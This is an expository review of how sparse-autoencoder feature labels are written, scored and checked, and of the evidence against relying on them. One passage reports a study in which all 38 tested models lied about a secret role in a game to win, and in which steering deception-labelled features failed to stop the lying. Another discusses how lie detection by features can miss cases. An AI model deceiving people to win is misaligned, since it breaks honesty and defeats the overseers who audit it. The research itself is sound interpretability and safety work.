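In the full text, the feature is active on 0.01% of tokens. The label picks out 60% of those tokens, but it also wrongly picks out 0.044% of the inactive ones. Its precision, the share of the tokens it picks out on which the feature is active, is therefore only 12%. In a test with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, the same label's precision is 99.9%. A test with 100 random inactive tokens has only about a 4% chance of including even one of the label's false alarms.

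A second label that fits exactly 600 tokens, all of them active, also has a balanced accuracy of 80%. A correlation over all 10 million tokens would separate the two labels (0.27 for the broad one and 0.77 for the narrow one), but nobody computes it for millions of features, because a scoring model would have to process the whole text for each feature.

One remedy is to choose inactive passages that are likely to fool a bad label. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds as many as 50 passages in which the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active. It also has two language models write labels and score each other's. For human raters, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) uses importance sampling, showing people mostly informative inputs and then reweighting their answers so that the estimate still applies to ordinary data. This greatly reduced the number of ratings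 needed for neurons in vision models.

### Labels that describe the input but not the effect

Even a label that predicts a feature's activity perfectly may not describe what the feature does. In 2023 OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The model might use it to start the next word with a capital letter or to count sentences, and the label "full stops" fits both.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, measured how much labels miss in this way. One feature they studied is active mainly on sentences about business and competition, but when they strengthened it, the model wrote more about war. Together, these results suggest that the feature represents phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which a label based on only the inputs or only the outputs would not reveal.

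They used two methods to write labels based on how a feature affects the model's output. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its internal state into scores for each possible next token, and gives the explainer model the tokens with the highest and lowest results. The second sets the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and gives the explainer model the tokens whose scores change most. Both take much less compute than searching a large body of text for passages that activate the feature.

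The researchers then tested each label in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the average activation was higher for the first five. In the output test, the model containing the feature wrote three sets of texts, one with that feature strengthened and two with a different random feature strengthened in each. A judge model picked the set that best matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

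Across four language models, labels written from inputs usually did better on the input test, and labels written from outputs did better on the output test, often by margins of up to 15–30%. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence did best on both tests. The input test is lenient. The label in the invented example is right about 12% of the time, so if each of five sentences contains one word that fits it, there is a 47% chance that at least one sentence activates the feature. That is enough to pass if none of the other five sentences activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that a pass-or-fail threshold may be too simple and that the output test is noisy.

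They also compared the input and output labels of 100 features by hand, using only labels that had passed both tests. In 41% of cases the labels were similar. In 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23% the output label was a more general version of the input label. In the remaining 13% the labels had no clear relation.

Paulo and colleagues found something similar with a score of their own for effects. It measures how much more likely a scoring model thinks a label is after reading text that the model wrote with the feature strengthened, compared with text that it wrote normally:

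S = E[ log p(label | text with the feature strengthened) ] − E[ log p(label | ordinary text) ]

Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on E, an average over prompts, than features with high ones. One such feature makes the model write words connected with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. An automatic pipeline that uses only inputs would give it a poor label and a poor score, and a researcher might discard it as meaningless.

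A feature can seem dead only because the text sample used to label it did not contain the right input. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features of Google's Gemma 2 model that had never been active in such a sample and wrote prompts from their output labels. These prompts activated 62% of the features from the model's main stream of activations and 9% of those from its MLP layers (the layers that contain its neurons). Many of the successful prompts were just a start marker and a single token, so some of these features may never matter in ordinary text.

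### Agents that revise their labels

People who label features look for counterexamples to their first guess and change the label if they find one. In 2023, OpenAI similarly had GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples to a label and revise it after seeing the neuron's activations on them, which raised the scores.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a more elaborate version. Their agent starts from a one-shot label and writes twelve prompts that should activate the feature and twelve similar ones that shouldn't. It runs them through the model, scores the label on seven measures, including versions of detection and fuzzing, and proposes a revision to improve the lowest score. It can repeat this up to four times. If two quite different labels are about equally well supported, it reports both and marks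 the feature as polysemantic.

In one case the original label described expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The agent noticed that the active passages were in informal French, which the label didn't mention. This is the kind of improvement a person would make.

The measured gains are less convincing. For each feature, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked the original label and all its revisions together and counted how often a revision came first:

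| Model writing the labels | Features | Original label ranked first | A revision ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

They conclude that revision consistently beats the one-shot label. But each original label was ranked against up to four revisions. If all five were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time. Gemini's revisions came first almost exactly that often. Claude's original labels came first 10 times out of 60, compared with 12 expected by chance, so the difference could easily be luck. GPT-4o mini's original labels came first nearly twice as often as chance would predict, so its typical revision was probably worse than the original.

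The measures also have problems. The paper's version of fuzzing marks one or two random tokens in an active passage and asks a model whether they are responsible for the activation. A "yes" counts in the label's favour, although a precise label should usually get a "no" because the tokens are random. Detection used only five passages of each kind. For one feature, the labels "Coding snippets and equations" and "Terms related to medical research and methodologies" both got a perfect detection score. The agent marked this feature as polysemantic, which may be right, but the scores give little reason to prefer either label.

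A better experiment would compare the original label with the agent's final one on text the agent had not used, or give the one-shot method five attempts as well. Without that, the evidence shows that agents sometimes repair a bad label, but not how often they improve labels.

### What people find when they read the labels

In several recent papers, people check the labels directly. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, wanted to use Neuronpedia's labels as training data, and first inspected 200 random features from one layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the passages that activated the feature most had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, the label was inaccurate for 22 and accurate for 23, or 11.5% of all 200 features.

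This is the closest thing to an error rate for ordinary labels, but it comes from one layer of one SAE. With only 45 features, the true share of wrong labels could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to nearly two thirds. The researchers also had a reason to expect bad labels, since they were proposing to filter them out. They judged patterns from the strongest activations alone, so they may have dismissed some features that are better described by their effects. But they also noticed that features near the start of the SAE's list tended to have better labels, so someone who browses the first few hundred would get too favourable an impression of the rest.

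A wrong label on a public site can affect anything that relies on it, including published papers and the training of new explainer models. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports this problem in a comparison of a trained explainer model's labels with stored ones. People examined 100 cases in which a judge model had given the new label a score of zero. Poor stored labels accounted for 43.5% of them and mistakes by the judge for another 11%. The new label was clearly at fault in 27%, and the rest were features with too few activations to characterise well. Because these were all cases of disagreement, the figures don't give the share of stored labels that are wrong, but they do show that stored labels are an unreliable standard for judging new ones.

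Labels written by people have a related problem, which is that many features get the same label. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) looked at 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand for an earlier study. The researchers had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. They had labelled 101 features "plural nouns". Some of these may do the same thing in different parts of the network, so a shared label isn't always a mistake. But if the features differ, a person who wanted to switch one of them off could not tell from the label which to choose.

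The results look much better for labels that already have high scores. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained SAEs on a system for searching medical text, then had five medical experts read a label and a passage and judge whether the feature would be active. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages, with three misses and no false alarms. The 30 features came from the 60 with the highest scores, and half of the passages activated the feature. This is good evidence that experts can use the best labels, but weak evidence about how often those labels would raise false alarms in ordinary text, or about features outside the top 60.

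Researchers can also test labelling on components whose correct label they know. In 2023 Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and colleagues built artificial components that respond to text that fits a chosen description, such as containing sarcasm, and had a language model work out the description. According to Atkinson and Feucht, it recovered 88% of the descriptions, and about 67% when the researchers added a lot of noise or restricted the text available. Atkinson and Feucht point out that the text came from the same dataset as the descriptions, which probably made the task easier. Each component also had one clear meaning by design, unlike most of the features that Meng and colleagues looked at.

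### Which errors each score detects

The scores fail in different ways, so a label that passes one may still be wrong in a way another would detect.

| Test of a label | Errors it can detect | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation on strongly activating and random text | The label names the wrong concept, or the wrong tokens, for the feature's strongest activity | The label is too broad, or wrong about weak activations |
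| Detection with random inactive passages | The label describes the wrong kind of text, or is too narrow to cover weak activations | The label is too broad for a rare feature, or names the wrong word in the right passage |
| Fuzzing | The label points to the wrong tokens | The label leaves out the context that the feature needs |
| Detection with passages that activate a similar feature | The label is too broad to distinguish the feature from its neighbours | The label is too broad in some other direction |
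| Writing new text from the label | The label leaves out a condition, so that text which fits it doesn't activate the feature | The label is too narrow, or the new text happens to meet the missing condition |
| Strengthening the feature and reading the output | The label is wrong about what the feature makes the model write | The label is wrong about what activates the feature |
| A person reading the strongest examples | The examples have no common pattern, or the label doesn't match it | Anything that the examples don't include |

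Only the test of strengthening a feature measures the feature's effect. The other tests concern when the feature is active, so a label can pass all of them and still be wrong about the effect. Good label scores also don't show that the network learned the feature in training, since features from networks with random weights can also get good scores.

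## How a wrong label ends up in a published claim

A wrong label does little harm until a researcher uses it to find a feature, includes that feature in a circuit diagram, steers it (strengthens or weakens it while the model runs), and cites the result as evidence that the model "represents" something. There seems to be no published case that traces one wrong label through all these steps. But each step is well documented, and at most of them people can rely on the label without repeating the work behind it.

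### From a feature browser to a claim

Visitors to the Neuronpedia website can search more than 50 million features and other directions. Its founder, Johnny Lin, writes in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025) that labels let people understand a feature quickly without reading the text that activates it, but that automatic labelling often gets a feature wrong.

The same post introduced *np_max-act-logits*, a labelling method that Neuronpedia uses by default for some of its circuit diagrams. According to its settings, the method gives the explainer model the 24 tokens around a top activation and the ten tokens that the feature most promotes as the next token. The new method fixed some bad labels. For example, the older method had labelled one feature "citation numbers", although the token after its strongest activations was always "8", and the new method labels it "say 8". In 2026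 Neuronpedia also tried labels from natural language autoencoders, which are models trained to turn activations into text. It found the results "sometimes" reasonable and asked for volunteers to run proper tests. Visitors can choose to compare any label with the feature's strongest examples, which the site also displays.

People can search the site by entering a word, which returns the features whose labels are closest to it in meaning, or by running their own text through the model to see which features become active. Only the second method uses the features' behaviour. A label search for "deception" returns any feature that the explainer model wrongly connected with deception, and it misses features that track deception but have a different label.

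The next step is often an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to one output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed these graphs at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Even after they remove the less important parts, a graph can contain hundreds of features, so they group similar ones and name each group. They labelled features by hand, sometimes starting from an automatic label, because they found human labels more reliable. They also found that imperfect labels could still reveal a lot of the structure.

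Researchers group features by judgement. In a graph of how a model completes a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, one group includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". Ameisen and colleagues disclose this, and the choice is reasonable if the only question is what the feature does in this sentence. But someone who later uses the group's name as the feature's label will mislabel it. Outside Anthropic, researchers often start from Neuronpedia's labels. The forum post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes the usual workflow as grouping features by intuition and refining the groups by trial and error. Another forum post notes that the finished diagrams don't include label scores.

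A language model can also do the grouping. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives a model the features' descriptions and asks it to form and name the groups, at a cost of $0.05 to $0.60 per graph. The expected middle step appeared as a group for 97 of 100 prompts that take two steps to answer, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model's groups scored about as well as human-made groups on automatic measures. But the model works from the descriptions, so it is unlikely to detect a wrong one.

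Steering is the most serious recheck of a label before it appears in a published claim. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of whole groups of features and observed the downstream effects. When a model was adding 36 and 59, they suppressed the group for numbers ending in 6, and the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if the last digits were 9 and 9. Suppressing the group for numbers ending in 9 should then have given an answer ending in 2, but the model answered 91. They found that the effects mostly matched their diagrams, with some deviations like this one.

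A successful intervention supports the group as a whole, but it doesn't confirm every label in it. If four of five features do what the group's name implies, steering all five may work as expected even though the fifth label is wrong. An effect can also fit more than one explanation. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), which asks researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims, describes an experiment by Makelov and colleagues. Changing a model's activations along what looked like the right direction had the expected effect, but so did changing them along a direction at right angles to it.

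In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo write that researchers often skip this check for automatic labels. They ran 45,596 interventions on groups they had labelled using fixed rules, and the groups behaved as predicted in all four subject areas they tested. So group labels can hold up well, at least for simple facts in a small model.

When a paper reports that a model "represents deception", its readers usually see only the name of a feature or group. They have to trust that somebody read the examples. They also have to guess what "represents" means, because a feature that is active on text about deception may not be active when the model itself deceives someone.

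### How small error rates grow

Two examples with invented numbers show why a low error rate for single labels gives limited comfort.

Suppose an account of a circuit depends on ten labels, each with a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so the account is wholly right about 35% of the time. For it to be wholly right 90% of the time, each label would have to be about 99% reliable. Many accounts can survive a mistake, and the chance of at most one wrong label is 74%. If the errors are correlated, as they may be when one explainer model wrote all ten labels, a perfect account is more likely, but so is one with several wrong labels.

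In the other example, an SAE has a million features. Twenty are truly about deception and have labels that say so. Of the remaining 999,980, one in 10,000 has a label that wrongly mentions deception. A keyword search then returns

20 + 999,980 / 10,000 ≈ 120 hits

of which about 100, or 83%, are wrong. An auditor who read a random sample of 1,000 labels would have only about a 10% chance of seeing even one of these mistakes. The search brings nearly all of them together, because it selects features for having the label and wrong labels qualify as easily as right ones.

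Checking the hits helps a lot. Suppose a researcher reads examples for all 120 features and keeps 90% of the correct hits and 10% of the wrong ones. She is left with 18 correct features and 10 wrong ones, so 36% are still wrong. A second, equally good check that makes different mistakes would reduce this to about 6%. A second check would help much less if she only reread the same strongest examples that the explainer model saw.

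### Readings that closer tests changed

A neuron's label can depend on which texts researchers use to find it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google warned of this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), two years before automatic labelling began. They looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model. Among questions from Quora, these were about the meanings of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events, often beginning with a date. In novels, they were mostly about people taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have had a convincing label that did not fit the other two.

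Two people then judged sets of ten sentences for 25 randomly chosen neurons, without knowing whether the sentences strongly activated the neuron or were picked at random. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the strongly activating sets and 14% of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections of text. Random directions in BERT's activations produced patterns 82% of the time, about as often as the neurons did. A readable pattern among the strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents anything in particular. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will include some cluster of related text.

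Later researchers knew about this warning but only partly followed it. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) discusses the illusion and uses examples from several kinds of text, but leaves neurons' weaker activations to future work.

*How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, the forum post that reported the missing label scores, ran into problems with those weaker activations. Its author labelled 40 random features of Google's Gemma 3 27B from their five strongest examples, then tested the labels on the next ten. The scores were close to chance. One label referred to Redbubble, a website for selling printed designs, and it fit the top three examples. The fourth was about selling honey, the seventh was a software release note, and the eighth was about an Indian bandit. With 40 features and ten examples each, the average is weak evidence, and the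 author doubts the scores as well as the labels, but the Redbubble label is clearly too narrow.

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested feature labels that come up in a search for deception. The researchers put models into a game in which lying about their secret role was the easiest way to win, and all 38 models lied at least once. In one of Google's Gemma models, features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive during most of the lies. The researchers also searched for deception-related features in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and steered more than 100 of them, but the model kept lying whether they turned the features up or down. Steering a feature labelled as about bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

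The paper calls these findings preliminary, which is appropriate with between 2 and 30 trials per model. The labels may also have been right in a narrow sense, since a feature can respond to stories about betrayal and have nothing to do with whether the model is lying. In that case, the mistake would be inferring from the label that the feature is involved when the model lies.

The most thorough correction concerns features for reasoning. Several research groups had looked for them by comparing text that contains step-by-step reasoning with text that doesn't, and keeping the features whose activity differed most. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, keeping the top 100 features each time. They then inserted a few of the words most associated with each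 feature into ordinary text. This noticeably raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. The higher figures include small effects. In the combinations that the paper reports in most detail, 23% to 66% of features showed a large effect.

For features that passed, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro guess what the feature detected and try to prove the "reasoning" reading wrong. The model wrote text without reasoning that should activate the feature, and reworded real reasoning so that the feature would not activate. The "reasoning" reading failed for all 248 features tested this way. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down". Ten rounds of targeted search would probably find exceptions to many useful labels too, and the result leaves open whether reasoning is spread over many features. But it shows that the original comparison could not distinguish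 reasoning from the phrases that usually accompany it.

Published corrections like these are rare, and they mostly test a method or a sample of labels. Even Ma and colleagues tested features that they had selected with the earlier groups' method. The small number of corrections is weak evidence that labels are accurate, because researchers have little reason to retest a label that looks sensible. When Meng and colleagues checked, they rejected about half of the labels they could assess. The rarity of corrections also doesn't show that the literature is full of false claims, because most wrong labels belong to features that nobody cites, and the people who draw circuit diagrams often replace labels before using them.

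### Checks that stop an error

The simplest safeguard is to reread the raw examples over the feature's full range of activation. Taking five passages from each tenth of the range gives 50 passages, which a person can read in a few minutes. This check would have ruled out the Redbubble label. It can't show whether the feature responds to text outside the collection, which is why Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets.

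A researcher can cover some of that gap by writing new test prompts, including text that fits the label without its usual vocabulary and text that uses the vocabulary but doesn't fit the label. This takes little compute. Ma and colleagues needed about three hours on one graphics processor for each combination, including the search for 100 candidate features and all the tests of their inputs.

An intervention needs a control because steering almost any feature hard enough will change what a model writes. The usual control is to steer random groups of features with the same strength. If the chosen group has a larger effect than each of 100 random groups, the chance of this happening by luck is about 1%. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a study in which random features did as well as trained ones at editing a model's behaviour, so a chosen group can easily fail to beat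 the random ones.

The choice of random features matters too. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) compares ten features with 100 groups of ten random ones. The ten came from a list of 112 features that had each switched a model's answer between honest and deceptive when steered. The paper's wording suggests that the random groups came from the same list. If so, the control can show whether the ten features stand out from the rest of the list, but not whether the list as a whole is better than arbitrary features. Any feature that flips an answer by accident would also get onto the list, so the test needs prompts that weren't used to build the list.

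The last safeguard is to report which labels a person checked, and how. A general statement that human labels were more reliable doesn't show which boxes in a diagram have human labels. In the invented ten-label example, checking seven labels until each is 99% reliable raises the chance that all ten are right from 35% to 68%. Reporting which seven were checked would also show readers which three are less reliable.

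Nobody seems to have counted how often published work uses these four safeguards. Lin and Liu come closest. They examined ten well-known interpretability papers and found that three partly tested the assumptions behind their causal claims and none tested them fully. In a further 30 papers, coded from titles and abstracts, they found no section that set out such assumptions. They chose the papers deliberately and say that the counts don't estimate how common the problem is. Their standard also differs from checking labels. They give *Towards Monosemanticity* a "no", although its researchers switched off the Arabic feature and looked for it in a second model. The audit also wrongly describes that paper as a study of GPT-2, so its individual verdicts need some caution.

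Wider counts exist for explainable AI, the larger field of methods for explaining what AI systems do. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a different paper with the same short title, used a language model to classify 617 papers from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 56% claimed to test whether their explanations matched the model's behaviour and 11% included a study with users. The classifier agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of 25 answers. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports a much lower figure for human validation from a broader search of the literature. Both concern whether explanations help the people who receive them, and a paper could do well on either count even if nobody had read a feature's weaker activations.

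## Automating a method whose validity is disputed

Rereading examples can catch a label that is wrong about its feature, but it can't show that the feature was a poor thing to label. A labelling pipeline doesn't depend on how the network works. If someone gave the pipeline a rule that is active on every five-letter word, with no neural network involved, a good explainer model would label it "five-letter words" and get a high score.

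The pipeline can work as designed on features that have little to do with the network's computation. Labels take so little effort to produce that their number can grow greatly without anyone understanding the network better. Whether this has happened depends on how good SAE features are as units of explanation, which researchers have disputed since 2024.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

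Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on networks with random weights. They compared trained models from the Pythia family of language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with three random versions. One had the weights from before training began. The other two had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one of these kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input). As a control, they also ran the trained models on inputs in which each token got a new random vector every time it occurred, so no token had a consistent meaning.

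For each SAE, a language model labelled 100 randomly chosen features and scored the labels by fuzzing, which tests whether a label points to the right tokens. The control scored near chance. The random networks scored much closer to the trained ones than to the control, and in the largest model the trained and random results overlapped. In the smallest models the random networks did noticeably worse. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose label scores separated trained one-layer networks from random ones.

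A random network has learned no concepts, so its readable features must come from elsewhere, probably from the text itself. Suppose an activation x is the sum of a few directions (the columns of a matrix D) with strengths z. Multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives

x = Dz, so Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed but the strengths haven't, so an SAE can still find the new directions. Real networks also have nonlinear steps. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks might even make their inputs sparser, but they leave open which effect matters most in language models.

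Many of the resulting features respond to a single token. One feature in a random network responded most strongly to "Stark", as in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and the explainer model labelled it as nouns for people or things with authority over something. In the trained networks, but not the random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens. So SAEs do find something extra in a trained network, but the average label score doesn't show it.

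Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE instead. In the version that came closest to an ordinary SAE, each feature's direction started out random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that starting direction throughout training (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). These restricted SAEs had an average label score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. They also performed similarly to ordinary SAEs at detecting concepts with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and at editing facts such as which country Paris is in (0.73 against 0.72).

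This result is less damaging than it sounds, because the restricted features still had plenty of room to move towards real concepts. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02 in the 2,304-dimensional activations of Google's Gemma 2 2B, the main model in the study. SAEs with completely frozen directions are a cleaner test, and they did clearly worse than ordinary SAEs at editing facts (0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74). But they still matched ordinary SAEs at detecting concepts in at least one setting, so a good result on that test is weak evidence that an SAE has learned anything.

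Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance. But three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. The SAEs mainly recovered the most common directions. The researchers present these results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against the method.

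### Different features from the same network

If SAEs found the features that a network uses, training one twice should give roughly the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order but different random seeds, which set the starting weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in the other, and counted the pair as shared if the two features' weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 42% of the features were shared. For a larger SAE on Meta's Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

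In a comparison of nine SAEs with 32,768 features each, about 35% of the features appeared in only one SAE. Labelling every feature would produce 294,912 labels for about $60 at EleutherAI's cost per label, and roughly 103,000 of those labels would describe features found in only one SAE.

The labels alone aren't enough to identify the features that appear in only one run. Features that appeared in more runs had higher label scores on average, but many that appeared in only one also scored well. For example, a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations scored 0.865, but its counterpart in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up a network's activations, not a complete list of the features the network uses.

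Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared in the other 95. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to punctuation and fragments of words.

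The unstable features cover a similar region of activation space from run to run, so they aren't just noise. SAEs seem to choose different directions within that region, much as two people can describe positions on the same floor using different pairs of axes. A label for one of these directions might then be arbitrary even though the group captures something real. The researchers reproduced the effect in artificial data, but say this doesn't prove that it explains every unstable feature.

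### Features that miss some cases

A feature can also be stable and easy to label but inactive on cases that its label covers. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a Gemma 2 feature that seems to detect words starting with S. It is active on most such words but not on "short". A second feature, for "short", is active instead, and its direction includes a component that means "starts with S". Switching off this second feature reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than switching off any other feature. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component, switching off the rest of the feature had little effect.

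They call this feature absorption. It follows from the penalty on active features in the SAE's training objective. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions s and w, each of length 1 and at right angles to each other. An SAE can represent the word "short" by activating both features at strength 1, or by activating one feature whose direction is s + w. The reconstruction is the same, but the penalties differ:

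two features: λ · (1 + 1) = 2λ

one feature: λ · ‖s + w‖ = √2 · λ ≈ 1.41λ

Training therefore favours an SAE in which the "starts with S" feature is inactive on "short". Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss in a simple case where one concept always implies another. Many concepts are related this way. A feature for lying could be inactive on lies about money if a separate feature covers them, and an auditor who relied on the lying feature would miss those lies.

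The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had released publicly, and more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure counts only cases where one other feature clearly takes over, so it probably underestimates the problem.

Automatic labelling is poorly suited to detecting absorption. The explainer model reads texts that activate the feature, so it doesn't see cases where the feature should activate but doesn't. Adding random inactive passages rarely helps, since few contain "short" without another word that starts with S. Chanin and colleagues could find the gap because they already knew which words start with S.

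### Comparisons with simple probes

Researchers can avoid arguing about which features are real by testing whether SAEs help with a practical task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. The standard approach is to train a probe on the model's activations. For the SAE version, the researchers trained a classifier on only the features (up to 128) whose activity differed most between the two answers.

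They measured what a practitioner would gain by having SAE probes as an extra option. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its performance on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Under normal conditions, the SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including it made average test performance slightly worse. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more when training data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled, but found no meaningful gain in those conditions either.

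An earlier report from Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes, but it used only one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that its ordinary probes had also been too weak. When they let SAE probes use every token in a text instead of only the last, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they also gave ordinary probes a good way to use every token, the share fell to 8.7%.

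A sensible label can mislead. For example, a feature labelled as mentions of living rooms picked out English sentences containing "living room" with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On French translations of the sentences, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase.

Google DeepMind researchers also published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks in 2025, which Korznikov and colleagues count among a growing number of such findings. All of these findings concern tasks in which someone already knows what to look for, and probes should be strongest on such tasks.

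### The case for continuing

Defenders of SAEs can argue that researchers should fix the training methods. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on the same layer of GPT-2:

| Training method | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (the original method, with a penalty on active features) | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
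| TopK (keeps a fixed number of the strongest features) | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK (trains one SAE for several such numbers) | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

JumpReLU explains nearly as much variance as TopK with about a third as many unstable features, so the choice of method matters. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs by pooling the features that reappeared most often across runs, and these had fewer unstable features and reconstructed activations no worse. But the original method is the most stable of the four and reconstructs activations worst, so choosing methods by reconstruction alone would have led researchers towards less stable features. Better training hasn't clearly made SAEs more useful either. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types released between October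 2023 and December 2024, newer ones seemed slightly better for probing, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A better argument is that SAEs can find things nobody was looking for. A probe needs examples of a known concept, whereas an SAE produces a list of candidates for people to inspect. Kantamneni and colleagues found an example in a standard dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text often did not match the dataset's labels, and many of the mismatched sentences were ungrammatical. Three language models judged 1,000 sentences, and their majority vote differed from the dataset's label on 25%. On these sentences, the single feature did considerably better than an ordinary probe trained on the faulty labels.

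The researchers later found that an ordinary probe could also have led them to the errors, but they noticed the problem because of the SAE. Public sites already store labels and examples for many features, which is a practical advantage, but some of the labels are wrong. For example, the feature that best identified places in Italy was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Automation might help, since cheap labelling and scoring would let researchers compare rival methods quickly and drop the bad ones. Training one of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor, so even small groups can run such comparisons. But the comparisons are only useful if the measure can distinguish good methods from bad ones, and the label score could not reliably distinguish a trained network from a random one. Seed stability does better on this test. Gerasimov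 and colleagues found that the share of stable features fell sharply when they replaced GPT-2 with a random network, although label scores could stay high.

The history so far gives this argument only partial support. Automatic labelling contributed to one of the main criticisms, because Heap and colleagues needed thousands of scored labels to show that scores were similar for random and trained networks. Researchers found the other problems mostly through ordinary computation. Paulo and Belrose compared the weights of different SAEs, Chanin and colleagues used the spelling of words, and Kantamneni and colleagues used classifiers much older than language models. People seem to have thought of all these tests, and labels came in later, if at all. A later result is more encouraging for automation. GPT-5 could predict from the labels alone whether a feature was stable, with 88% accuracy, so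 labels contain some information about which features to distrust.

Once people have designed such controls, applying them automatically to every new method takes little effort. A pipeline that includes random networks, several seeds and simple probes could reject a bad method within days, while one that only writes and scores labels would keep producing labels for it.

### What has partly replaced sparse autoencoders

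Researchers still study SAEs. Most of a long chapter in the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues covers SAEs and related methods, with separate sections on absorption and instability across seeds. But interest has also moved to methods that describe activations in words without first building a list of features.

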